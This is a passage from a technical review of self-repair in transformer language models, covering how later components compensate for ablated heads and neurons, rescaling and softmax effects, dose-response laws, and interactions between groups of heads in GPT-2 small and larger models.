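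Total effect includes a head's indirect effects but mixes them with how the network compensates for the head's removal. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect that is perfectly repaired should count as irrelevant, or as important but compensated for. Both answers are defensible, because the direct effect describes what the head wrote in the actual run, while the total effect describes what would have happened without it.

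Knowing both the direct and total effects still isn't enough, as McGrath and colleagues show with two toy circuits. In each, a component x copies the input u, a second component f responds, and the output is y = x + f.

- In the erasure circuit, f is always −x, so the output is always 0.
- In the self-repair circuit, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and becomes u if x is changed, so the output is always u.

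If x is set to 0 and f is held at its original value, the output falls by u in both circuits. If f can respond, the output does not change in either. The two circuits therefore have the same direct effect and the same total effect, but x produces the entire output in the self-repair circuit and has no influence on the final output in the erasure circuit. Telling the circuits apart requires looking at what f does.

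The formula also misses some compensation because it starts from a loss of direct effect. Suppose a head has no direct effect and only passes on the position of a name. If another head supplies the same information after the ablation, the logit does not change, and the formula gives a self-repair of zero. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their study.

Ahmad and colleagues criticise both measurements. Reading a component's contribution through the final matrix becomes less reliable the further the component is from the output, and they think this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers. They also object that ablation removes an uncontrolled amount of the signal. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, would remove the distinction. Setting it to 0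 puts it three times as far below the midpoint as the false statement does, so later components respond to a strong signal for "false" rather than to a missing signal. The amount of self-repair a study reports therefore depends partly on the replacement value.

They prefer to swap in the value from the matching statement and measure the total effect. On a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons per model (one in Llama-3-8B) accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the model's margin between the right and wrong verdicts. Compensation therefore does not always hide an important component from an intervention.

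### Whether the important components still stand out

Rushing and Nanda offer circuit researchers some reassurance. A circuit only has to include the components that matter, and a few usually matter far more than the rest. Suppose three heads have direct effects of 3.0, 2.0 and 0.1. If the network restores 70 percent of the first two effects and none of the third, the total effects of ablating each head are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the first two still stand out. McGrath and colleagues similarly note that automated searches retain some signal as long as compensation is below 100 percent.

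This is a reasonable defence for the most prominent components on varied text. It is weaker on the narrow tasks that most circuit research studies, because repair there can be complete or overshoot. In Pythia-1B, for example, ablating heads that matter for the name task improved the result. Uneven repair is also a problem for borderline components. A head with a direct effect of 0.4 that is 80 percent repaired has a total effect of 0.08, so it would rank below an unrepaired head with a direct effect of 0.1. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation, in which case the errors would not be random.

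The defence doesn't cover the backups, since ablating a backup while the main component still works may have very little effect. Gong and colleagues tested how well various scores pick out the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small. For each score, they measured the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. The effect of ablating each head alone in the intact model gave 0.60, and the best score taken from the intact model reached 0.67. The growth in each head's ablation effect once the name movers were removed gave 0.94. They also prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same output, sensitivity and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on those quantities can always separate them.

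Head rankings can change a lot even between forms of patching. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) ranks all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by two patching measures, which differ in whether the rest of the circuit receives the original input or an altered one. Four of the backup heads rank between 4th and 12th with the altered input and between 15th and 128th with the original.

The largest discrepancy comes from small transformers trained to sort. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), ablating certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. The joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points across ten training runs. In the run with the largest loss, the single ablations slightly improved accuracy, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73 percent to zero. A search that tested these components individually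 would have discarded all of them.

Even where the right components stand out, the defence only covers which ones belong in the circuit. A counterfactual claim also requires the size of the effect of ablating them. The three name movers clearly belong in GPT-2 small's name circuit, yet ablating all three barely lowers the logit difference.

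## What restores the output after an ablation

An ablation can leave the output unchanged because a later component either replaces the ablated component's contribution or stops cancelling it. McGrath and colleagues illustrate each case with a toy circuit in which a component f responds to x, a copy of the input u. Setting x to 0 raises f by u in both circuits, from −u to 0 in the erasure circuit and from 0 to u in the self-repair circuit. The two cases differ only in the starting value of f. In real models, a component can start anywhere between these values, and some of the compensation involves no later component.

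### Copy suppression

The best-understood case of cancelling is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that it has one main job on ordinary text, well beyond the name task. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
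3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

They checked the last two steps in the weights. For 95.72 percent of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than any other. For 84.70 percent, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose scores the head lowers most. They then kept only these two operations and mean-ablated the rest of the head's behaviour. On web text, the reduced head kept 76.9 percent of the original's effect on the model's predicted probabilities.

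On the name task, the name movers write the prediction "Mary" into the residual stream, which makes head 10.7 attend to "Mary" and lower its score. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the head attends to "Mary" less and lowers its score less, without any part of the network having to detect a loss.

To see how much of the repair works this way, McDougall and colleagues measured how the ablation changed each later head's contribution to the logit difference, then added up the changes. The two negative heads supplied 39 percent of the total. That total covers only attention heads, so it leaves out anything else that helps restore the output.

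Backup heads work the opposite way. They attend less to a name when the name movers predict it, and they raise the score of whatever name they attend to. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its score more. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' signal that directly predicts "Mary", and most backup heads responded much as before. Something else in the name movers' output must therefore control them, but it is still unclear what.

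The negative heads also compensate for each other. Without head 10.7, a copied prediction stays stronger, so the other negative head, 11.10, suppresses it more.

Negative heads, which work against the model's own predictions, may still be useful. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, which fits the idea that negative heads help the model hedge. But the head may instead have formed to stop naive copying, with better calibration as a by-product. McDougall and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

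### Neurons that erase

MLP layers also cancel part of what earlier components add to a logit, as McGrath and colleagues saw in their Chinchilla model. Rushing and Nanda traced this behaviour to individual neurons and explained it with a simple example. A component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N, which responds to P, adds −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. If ablating P also brings N to zero, the logit falls by only 0.3x, although P's direct effect was x. The self-repair of 0.7x comes entirely from N no longer subtracting, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

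The example depends on N responding to P. If an earlier component drove both of them, N would still subtract 0.7x after P was ablated, and the logit would fall by the full x.

Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which sits just before the last MLP layer. On each of the 2 percent of tokens where that layer repaired the most, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. That neuron had typically been lowering the right token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, even though the layer as a whole had almost always been raising it. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the top one alone made up for at least 10 percent of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases.

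Such figures make the repair look more concentrated in a few neurons than it is. Anyone who picks the largest rise out of thousands, separately for each token, will find a large one. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40 percent of the neurons change slightly and that these changes mostly cancel out, so the top few rises can add up to more than the layer's whole repair. The neurons involved also differ from text to text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. A researcher therefore probably couldn't correct a circuit's predictions by adding a short list of erasing neurons to it.

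### The final rescaling

Some repair happens after the last layer has finished. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Let r be the final stream, w the vector that reads off the right token's score, and L the logit in the intact run. Then

L = (r · w) / S.

Suppose we ablate a head that has nothing after it except this rescaling. The stream changes by Δh and the scale becomes S′, so the new logit is

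L′ = (r · w + Δh · w) / S′.

We can write r · w as S × L. We can also write Δh · w as S × ΔD, where ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting L gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) L + (S/S′) ΔD.

If the ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, S/S′ is above 1, and dividing by the smaller scale amplifies everything that is left. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the change in the logit is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2 percent change in scale restores 58 percent of the loss.

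The stream tends to shrink because the output of a head that strongly predicts the right token usually points in a similar direction to the outputs of other components. If the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 1 in the same direction, removing that output leaves a length of 9. Removing an output at right angles to the stream would leave about 10.05. Rushing and Nanda found that, on the tokens where head 11.2 of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91 percent under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head in that layer could raise the right token's logit even though the head had been increasing it.

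This kind of repair multiplies all the remaining logits by the same factor, so it can widen the right answer's lead but can't restore a lead that the ablation removed. Its measured size depends on which score a study reports. The 2 percent change that adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56, the average for GPT-2 small on the name task.

Across several models and many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores about 30 percent of an ablated head's direct effect. They took the total repair on each head's top tokens, subtracted the contributions of later heads and MLP layers, and divided the remainder by the direct effect, limiting each percentage to between 0 and 100. They treat the result as a sign that rescaling matters, not as a precise figure. With those limits, an average of 30 percent could mean that rescaling restores 30 percent of the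 effect on every token, or all of it on 30 percent of the tokens and none on the others.

### Redistribution inside an attention head

An attention head can hide a loss within itself. For each token up to the current one it computes a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the scores, the weight on token j is

s(j) = e^a(j) / (e^a₁ + e^a₂ + …).

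Lowering one score therefore raises all the other weights. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three tokens that have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values.

| Scores ablated | Weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| The first | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| The second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

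Something similar could happen in a sentence that mentions Mary twice. If a head attends equally to both mentions, blocking one would move its attention to the other, and the head would still copy "Mary". The earlier components that helped set the blocked attention score would then look unimportant.

The same redistribution misleads gradient methods, which estimate importance from the effect of a very small change. Let g(j) be how fast the output logit rises with the weight on token j, and let G be the average of these rates, weighted by the attention weights. The gradient of the logit with respect to score a(j) is then

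s(j) × (g(j) − G).

When all the tokens with substantial weight carry the same information, g(j) equals G and the gradient is zero (0.5 × (1 − 1) in the example). A researcher who checked a single ablation with a gradient would find that the two methods agreed, but both would be wrong about the score's importance.

Edin and colleagues looked for this effect in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In cases where several tokens contributed substantially, ablating the two highest scores together tended to have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. They estimated these effects at the head itself, without running the rest of the model, so that later components couldn't compensate. This isolates the mechanism but doesn't measure how much of a final logit it restores, so the result can't be compared with the 39 percent for copy suppression.

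To correct for self-repair, Edin and colleagues compute gradients as if the attention weights were spread more evenly. This improved estimates of importance in most of the models they tested, but they could not establish that the improvement came from undoing self-repair.

### Iterative inference

None of this explains why so many later components respond to what earlier ones have already done. A possible reason is what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, their conjecture that each layer improves a draft of the final prediction. Suppose an early component marks that a name has to be copied to the end of the sentence, and several heads could copy it. The earliest head to read the mark copies the name and writes a signal that copying is no longer needed. If we ablate that head, the mark remains but the signal never appears, so a later head copies the name.

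If heads write a "job done" signal, a head that receives its own output as input should have a smaller direct effect. Rushing and Nanda tested this by adding a head's output back into the stream it reads. In GPT-2 medium, the direct effect of head 21.1 shrank, and it shrank further as they scaled up the added output. But the direct effect of some other heads grew, which is the opposite of what a "job done" signal should cause. The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit the hypothesis better, since they can also move names when nothing is ablated.

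Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Induction heads and heads that copy information from the previous token don't seem to be repaired, although Rushing and Nanda describe this as anecdotal. Some circuits also need their steps in a fixed order. The S-inhibition heads in the name circuit have to run after the heads that find the repeated name and before the name movers, so it is hard to see them as just another refinement of an existing prediction.

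The hypothesis therefore looks most plausible for late heads that write the answer. The usual measure also works best for these heads, since it can miss the repair that follows ablating a head that mainly feeds other heads.

### Reaction or release

The main dispute is whether the network reacts to damage or whether ablation reveals an opposition between components that was already there. The second answer is trivially right in one sense, because the weights don't change during a run and so already determine what each component does after an ablation. The substantive questions are what the compensating component was doing in the intact model, and whether its output changes gradually or jumps once the ablation removes enough.

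Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention, because comparing only an intact run with an ablated one can't distinguish a gradual change from a jump. In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact asserted, for example by naming tennis instead of baseball as a player's sport. They use "core" to mean the one or two neurons in each model that carry more than half of its verdict.

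If a core neuron outputs a on the statement and a′ on its partner, with m halfway between, then replacing its output with any value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

The normal value has a dose of 1, the partner's value −1 and the midpoint 0. Standard ablations also have doses, but the researcher doesn't choose them. If a neuron outputs 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, zero ablation gives a dose of −3, and replacing the output with a dataset average of 3.5 gives a dose of 0.5. For another pair, on which the neuron outputs 3.1 and 2.9, the same average gives a dose of 5.

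Mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 on the true-or-false task. On the name task, it produced doses outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40 percent of sentence pairs at name mover 9.6 and 8 percent at name mover 9.9. Resample ablation within a task gives a dose near 1 or near −1 with roughly equal chance, depending on whether the substitute comes from a statement of the same kind or the opposite kind. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some of the apparent noise in self-repair is variation in dose. That is plausible, but they didn't reanalyse the noisy results on ordinary text.

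### The dose law

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later component contributed to the right verdict. They replaced its output with the value it took on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts disappeared. The results were close to the same kind of straight line as on the name task:

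contribution = own + γλ.

A component with a negative gain γ is called a counterweight because it pushes against the core. One with a positive gain is called a relay because it passes the core's signal on. The table shows the fitted lines worked out for two counterweights, averaged over true and false statements.

| Neuron | own | γ | Normal signal (λ = 1) | No signal (λ = 0) | Inverted signal (λ = −1) |
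|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 38 | −0.22 | −0.73 | −0.95 | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 27 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |

Both neurons work against the right verdict in the intact model and, according to these lines, still do when the core's signal is removed. The Gemma neuron supports the right verdict only when the core signals the wrong one. It opposes the core's signal in both cases, so its function hasn't changed. McGrath and colleagues' contrast between erasure and replacement then depends on where the line crosses zero.

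The effect of overriding a neuron varies a lot between models. With the core fully inverted, overriding the Gemma neuron cut the remaining margin on true statements from 1.55 to 1.08. Overriding the corresponding neuron in Llama-3-8B cut that model's margin only from 1.44 to 1.42.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that the core could influence. Two thirds were single neurons, and the rest were similarly small parts of heads and MLP layers. They used the weights to pick components that strongly raised or lowered words such as "true" or "wrong". Of the 81, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The relays contribute less as the signal weakens, so they add to the damage. The balance between the two kinds may well differ among components chosen another way.

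They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The R-squared on the test doses ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average). This is good evidence against a sharp switch in most of these components, but weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, because the test doses lay between the fitted ones. Joining the nearest measured points gave about a quarter of the squared error of the fitted lines, so the responses do curve a little.

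The gains can also be partly predicted from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector the core writes with the vectors through which each later component reads the stream. The closer the match, the larger the gain tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match predicts the order of the gains but not their values, and it doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as well with how much a component contributes in the intact model, so it may reflect general influence on the verdict more than a specific tendency to compensate.

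In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads within reach follow the law. The clearest exception, head 11.10, gave a curved response because it reads the name movers largely through head 10.7, which was also responding. When Ahmad and colleagues held 10.7 at its swapped value along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and almost four times as steep.

The gains across the ten heads total 1.30, and the two negative heads account for 0.92 of that, or about 71 percent, compared with the earlier 39 percent. McDougall and colleagues counted only what each head wrote directly to the logits, while the newer measure also includes a head's effects through other heads. A claim about a head's share of the repair should state how that share was measured.

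On balance, "release" describes the components in this study better than "reaction". But Ahmad and colleagues go too far in claiming that self-repair has a single explanation. Softmax redistribution takes place inside the head whose scores change, and the final rescaling needs no counterweight. Their evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, plus ten heads in a small model. The law also holds only up to full inversion, a dose of −1. Responses level off beyond that point, and zero ablation often lands there, so the law can't be used to predict the size of the repair after many standard ablations. It also doesn't cover components that are inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results don't rule out such components, and measurements of the intact model may be unable to identify them.

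### Two estimates for rescaling

Ahmad and colleagues also report that rescaling explains at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier estimate of about 30 percent, because the two percentages are shares of different quantities.

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Move core neurons towards their values on the opposite statement, and beyond |
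| What gets rescaled | The right token's whole logit | One later component's contribution |
| Share of what | The ablated head's direct effect | The rise in that component's contribution |
| Summary figure | An average over tokens and heads, with limits of 0 and 100 percent | The largest value among 12 listed cases |
| Result | About 30 percent | At most 4.5 percent |

A scale ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15. The same ratio changes a counterweight's contribution of −1.42 by only 0.03, and in the wrong direction, making the opposition slightly stronger. No positive factor could make a negative contribution positive. In half of the cases that Ahmad and colleagues list, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction from the change they observed.

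The interventions also differ in how they affect the norm of the residual stream. Deleting a head tends to reduce it, whereas swapping in the opposite signal need not, and an exaggerated swap can increase it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not extend to deletion. Rescaling can therefore restore a substantial part of a deleted head's effect on the logit and still explain almost nothing about why counterweights change.

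### Cancelling between neighbouring layers

If compensation is mostly release, cancelling should also be common in undisturbed models. Patrawala and colleagues found it between adjacent layers in five of seven model families. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, the vectors that adjacent layers added had an average cosine similarity of roughly −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If two layers add vectors of equal length, a value of −0.2 means that the later layer cancels a fifth of the earlier one's vector. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

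Training produces this pattern. In OLMo 7B, a model with public checkpoints, the pattern was absent 5 percent of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21 percent, and then strengthened. It appeared before any instruction tuning.

The cancelling is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues worked out how a layer responds to small changes in its input along the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest. Together these directions account for a little over 15 percent of that output's variance. Many had a response near −1, meaning the layer removes the whole addition. Another group had a response near 0.5, meaning the layer strengthens the addition by half. They suggest, but did not test, that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might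 add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the ones that don't fit.

If a layer removes part of what the previous layer wrote, it will remove less when an ablation leaves less to remove, and that would look like repair. This supports the idea of release, but only indirectly, because the measure doesn't track an answer's score.

### States that no input produces

Some self-repair may tell us little about how the model normally works, because an ablation can put the model in a state that no input would ever produce. Rushing and Nanda point out that the model was never trained to handle such states, so its response may be erratic. They first assumed that self-repair was deliberate, but changed their view because the final rescaling looks like a side effect of ordinary arithmetic when an ablation shortens the stream. They suspect that other cases are equally uninteresting,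 although they estimate that rescaling explains less than half of the repair.

They advise avoiding zero ablation, holding the rescaling factor at its original value, or changing only the path between two components instead of a component's whole output. Keeping the dose between −1 and 1, as Ahmad and colleagues do for their main results, is a further safeguard because it keeps the core neuron within the range of values it takes on the two statements. Even then, a neuron that signals "false" while the rest of the stream carries a true statement may create a state that no sentence produces, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

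The same problem affects Patrawala and colleagues' evidence from scaling a layer's contribution. They warn that removing or doubling the contribution puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that the boost they sometimes saw after removal may be unrelated to ordinary correction between layers. The observations from undisturbed runs are more reliable. They show that head 10.7 suppresses copied words in ordinary web text and that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other on ordinary documents.

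## Interaction between components

The more strongly earlier heads predict a name, the more strongly head 10.7 suppresses it, so the effect of ablating head 10.7 depends on whether those heads are intact. Researchers often ablate components one at a time and tabulate the effects. When the effects depend on one another, their sum can be a poor prediction of what happens when several components are removed together.

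### Two groups of heads

Let D(A) be the fall in the logit difference after ablating a group of components A, and D(A, B) the fall after ablating A and B together. The interaction between the two groups is

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B).

The interaction is also the amount by which B's effect changes when A is ablated. In the earlier example of two heads that can each supply the same 2 logits, ablating either one alone has no effect and ablating both lowers the logit by 2, so the interaction is +2. If the second head instead only passes on what the first one writes, ablating either head or both lowers the logit by 2, so the interaction is −2.

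Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured interactions in GPT-2 small's name circuit using prompts like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", where the right answer is "Bob". He ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over prompts built from the same template. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and ablating the eight backup heads lowered it by 0.350. If these effects added, ablating both groups together would lower it by 0.813, but the measured drop was 1.869. The interaction is therefore about 1.06, larger than the two separate effects combined.

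To show what this means for an answer, Erramilli supposes that the intact model favours Bob by 1.5 logits.

| | Predicted by adding | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating both groups | 0.813 | 1.869 |
| Bob's remaining lead | 0.687 | −0.369 |
| Name with the higher score | Bob | Alice |

The prediction makes Bob twice as probable as Alice, whereas the measured loss makes Alice about 1.4 times as probable as Bob. This reversal depends on the starting lead. With the average lead of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, Bob would stay ahead by 2.75 under the predicted loss and by 1.69 under the measured loss. A prediction that ignores the interaction is always wrong about the size of the loss, but it picks the wrong name only on sentences where the model was less sure at the start.

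Gong and colleagues found the same kind of excess with zero ablation and different sentences. The separate effects of the eleven heads added up to 0.67, but ablating them together had an effect of 1.30. The effects of random sets of eleven heads were roughly additive, so the excess isn't simply due to removing many heads at once.

### A larger interaction with the negative heads

The interaction between the name movers and the two negative name movers was larger still. Erramilli averaged it over eight versions of the task, made from four sentence frames with the names in either order. Ablating the name movers lowered Bob's lead by 0.304, and ablating the negative name movers raised it by 2.270. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would raise the lead by 1.966. The measured rise was only 0.136, so the interaction was 1.830.

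Once the name movers are ablated, the backup heads help more, while the negative heads do less harm because there is less of a prediction to suppress. These changes are close to opposite, but both interactions are positive, because ablating either group together with the name movers leaves the model worse off than you would expect from adding the separate effects. The sign of an interaction therefore doesn't identify its mechanism.

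| Groups ablated | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, zero ablation | Per pair of heads, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | about 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.045 |
| Name movers and negative heads | 1.83 | 1.68 | 0.305 |
| Backups and negative heads | about 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.031 |

The last column gives the average per possible pair, because there are eight backup heads and only two negative heads. It doesn't show which pairs are responsible.

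Even a complete table of pairs can fail to predict what happens when all three groups are missing. For groups A, B and C,

D(A, B, C) = D(A) + D(B) + D(C) + I(A, B) + I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C).

The last term is whatever the single effects and the pair interactions leave unexplained. In the name circuit, it was 0.319 under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation. These values are smaller than the main pair interactions but large enough to change the conclusion in a close case.

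In some systems, the last term accounts for the whole effect. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) gives the example of a rule that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. If all three inputs are random, the output is right half the time. Restoring one or two inputs to their true values doesn't improve on that, but restoring all three makes the output always right. Someone who tested only single inputs and pairs would conclude that no input mattered.

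Aghilar and colleagues therefore describe each component by a range. They measure how much it helps the prediction in every combination of the other components, then record the smallest benefit, the largest, and the benefit when it is the only one present. If the smallest benefit is well below the benefit when the component is alone, this indicates redundancy. If the largest is well above it, this indicates synergy, meaning that the component needs others to have its full effect. They applied this to ten heads in the name circuit and found that the smallest benefit of name mover 9.6 was negative, so including it made the prediction worse in at least one combination.

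### Which heads interact

The group figures don't show the large differences between heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports interactions between individual heads and the name movers as a group, measured by patching in activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | | About the same | At most 0.02 either way |
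| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 10.7 (negative) | −1.25 | 0.27 | 1.52 |

The three heads in the first row matter about as much after the name movers fail as before, even though they are among the four backups that most resemble name movers. They are better described as minor name movers that work alongside the main ones than as substitutes. Most of the change comes from heads that were working against the right name.

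Interactions also appear earlier in the circuit. Each of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, has a negative interaction with each of the nine earlier heads that detect the repetition. Heads that work in series show this pattern because an S-inhibition head has less to pass on when a detector is missing. The S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with the negative name movers. For example, head 10.7 does half as much harm without S-inhibition head 8.6.

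When large groups of heads are ablated, removing more heads can do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name by about 1.08 once the circuit is ablated. The interaction between the circuit and the rest is therefore about −2.5. Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so the average result is not due to a few unusual sentences.

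### Predicting untested combinations

An interaction matters for counterfactual claims if knowing it improves predictions about cases nobody has measured. Erramilli tested this with 240 combinations of ablated heads from the three groups, including one with no heads ablated. For each combination, he used mean ablation and measured the average logit difference over 256 pairs of names on one template. He then fitted a prediction rule to four fifths of the combinations and tested it on the rest, holding out a different fifth each time until he had tested the rule on all 239 combinations that ablated something.

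His starting rule had no interactions. It used only the number of heads missing from each group, but let the effect of each group grow unevenly, so that losing four backups could cost more than twice as much as losing two. He then added terms such as

c × (share of name movers ablated) × (share of negative heads ablated),

where c is a number fitted to the data.

| Rule | Average error, in logits | R-squared |
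|---|---|---|
| No interactions | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| With name movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| With name movers × negative heads | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| With backups × negative heads | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| With all three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

Adding a single interaction term between the name movers and negative heads cut the error by a third. Giving each head its own effect instead, without interactions, barely reduced it (to 0.379), so the error did not come from treating the heads in a group as interchangeable.

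Including the backup interaction reduced the error by only about 2 percent, although the interaction exceeds one logit when both groups are completely missing. Few of the 240 combinations came close to that, even though Erramilli included many with at least two of the three name movers ablated. A researcher could leave out the interaction when predicting typical partial damage and lose little accuracy, but would need it to predict the effect of losing the whole mechanism.

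This is good evidence that people can predict the effects of combined ablations despite self-repair. But the test conditions were favorable, because the new combinations came from the same mixture as the old ones and used the same template, and because Erramilli took the three groups from years of earlier work on this circuit.

### When adding works

In a second experiment, on Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli needed no interaction terms to predict the model's tendency to refuse a request. He measured this tendency by comparing the log-probability of four ways to begin a refusal with that of four ways to begin complying. He pushed the residual stream along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, rather than ablating heads. He varied how hard he pushed and at which of eight layers.

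He fitted the rules at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 and tested them at 0.75, on 128 new combinations of pushes and 224 new prompts. A rule that added up the layers' effects, with a simple correction for strength, reached an R-squared of 0.983. Adding all 28 pair interactions raised the R-squared only to 0.9835 and slightly increased the average error. The uncertainty range for the change in error ran from 3.6 percent worse to 5.7 percent better, so interactions may still offer a modest benefit.

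The two experiments don't show that larger models are more additive, because they differ in the intervention as well as the model. One important difference is the size of the change. Suppose an output is the product of two signals, both equal to 1. If each signal falls by a tenth, the output falls to 0.81, a loss of 0.19, and adding the separate losses gives 0.20. If both fall to zero, the output loses 1, but adding the separate losses gives 2. The Qwen pushes were small. Erramilli's error figures imply that the responses varied by only about 0.04, compared with shifts of one or two logits in GPT-2 small.

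*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves a related bound for the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the bypass) × (greatest curvature of the output).

Little interaction is possible if either change is small or the output responds linearly. Consistent with this, two patching measures that differ by exactly this interaction ranked the heads in GPT-2 small almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) on a task where the two prompts differed by one word. On the name task with three unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. Weak interventions do not guarantee a small interaction, though. In models where two neurons account for most of a true-or-false verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that weakening both neurons changed later components by more than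 the sum of the changes from weakening each one alone, even when the weakening was slight.

The other difference is what counts as a component. Researchers already knew that the name circuit's heads responded to one another, whereas the eight directions in Qwen came from a simple contrast between prompts. Erramilli tests the effect of this choice with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer, using a program that detects the letter A followed by B. If the list of components includes the finished detector, its effect simply adds to the others. If the list contains only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", adding their separate effects explains about half the variation, and the interaction between them explains the rest. The computation is the same in both cases, so whether a model has interactions depends partly on how the researcher divides it into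 components.

### Too many combinations to measure

The three-group formula extends to any number of components. The joint effect of a set is the sum of one interaction term for each non-empty subset, where the term for a single component is its own effect. A set of n components therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. Ten heads have 1,023, which is manageable, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³, including 10,296 for pairs.

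One way around this is to assume that most of the terms are close to zero. Ablating heads 2 and 5 together gives one equation, in which their separate effects and their interaction add up to the measured fall. Ablating other random sets of heads gives more equations. If only a few terms matter, an algorithm can find them from far fewer runs than there are terms. Erramilli tried this on an artificial system of 64 components, where he made four of the 2,080 possible single and pair effects nonzero. Between 64 and 72 runs were enough to recover those four, while testing each pair would have taken 2,016. Methods that left out pair effects explained less than half the variation, however well he fitted them.

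The method fails if the combinations are badly chosen. For example, if two heads are always removed together, no number of runs can separate their individual effects from their interaction. The method also fails if many small interactions matter, and nobody knows how often they do in language models.

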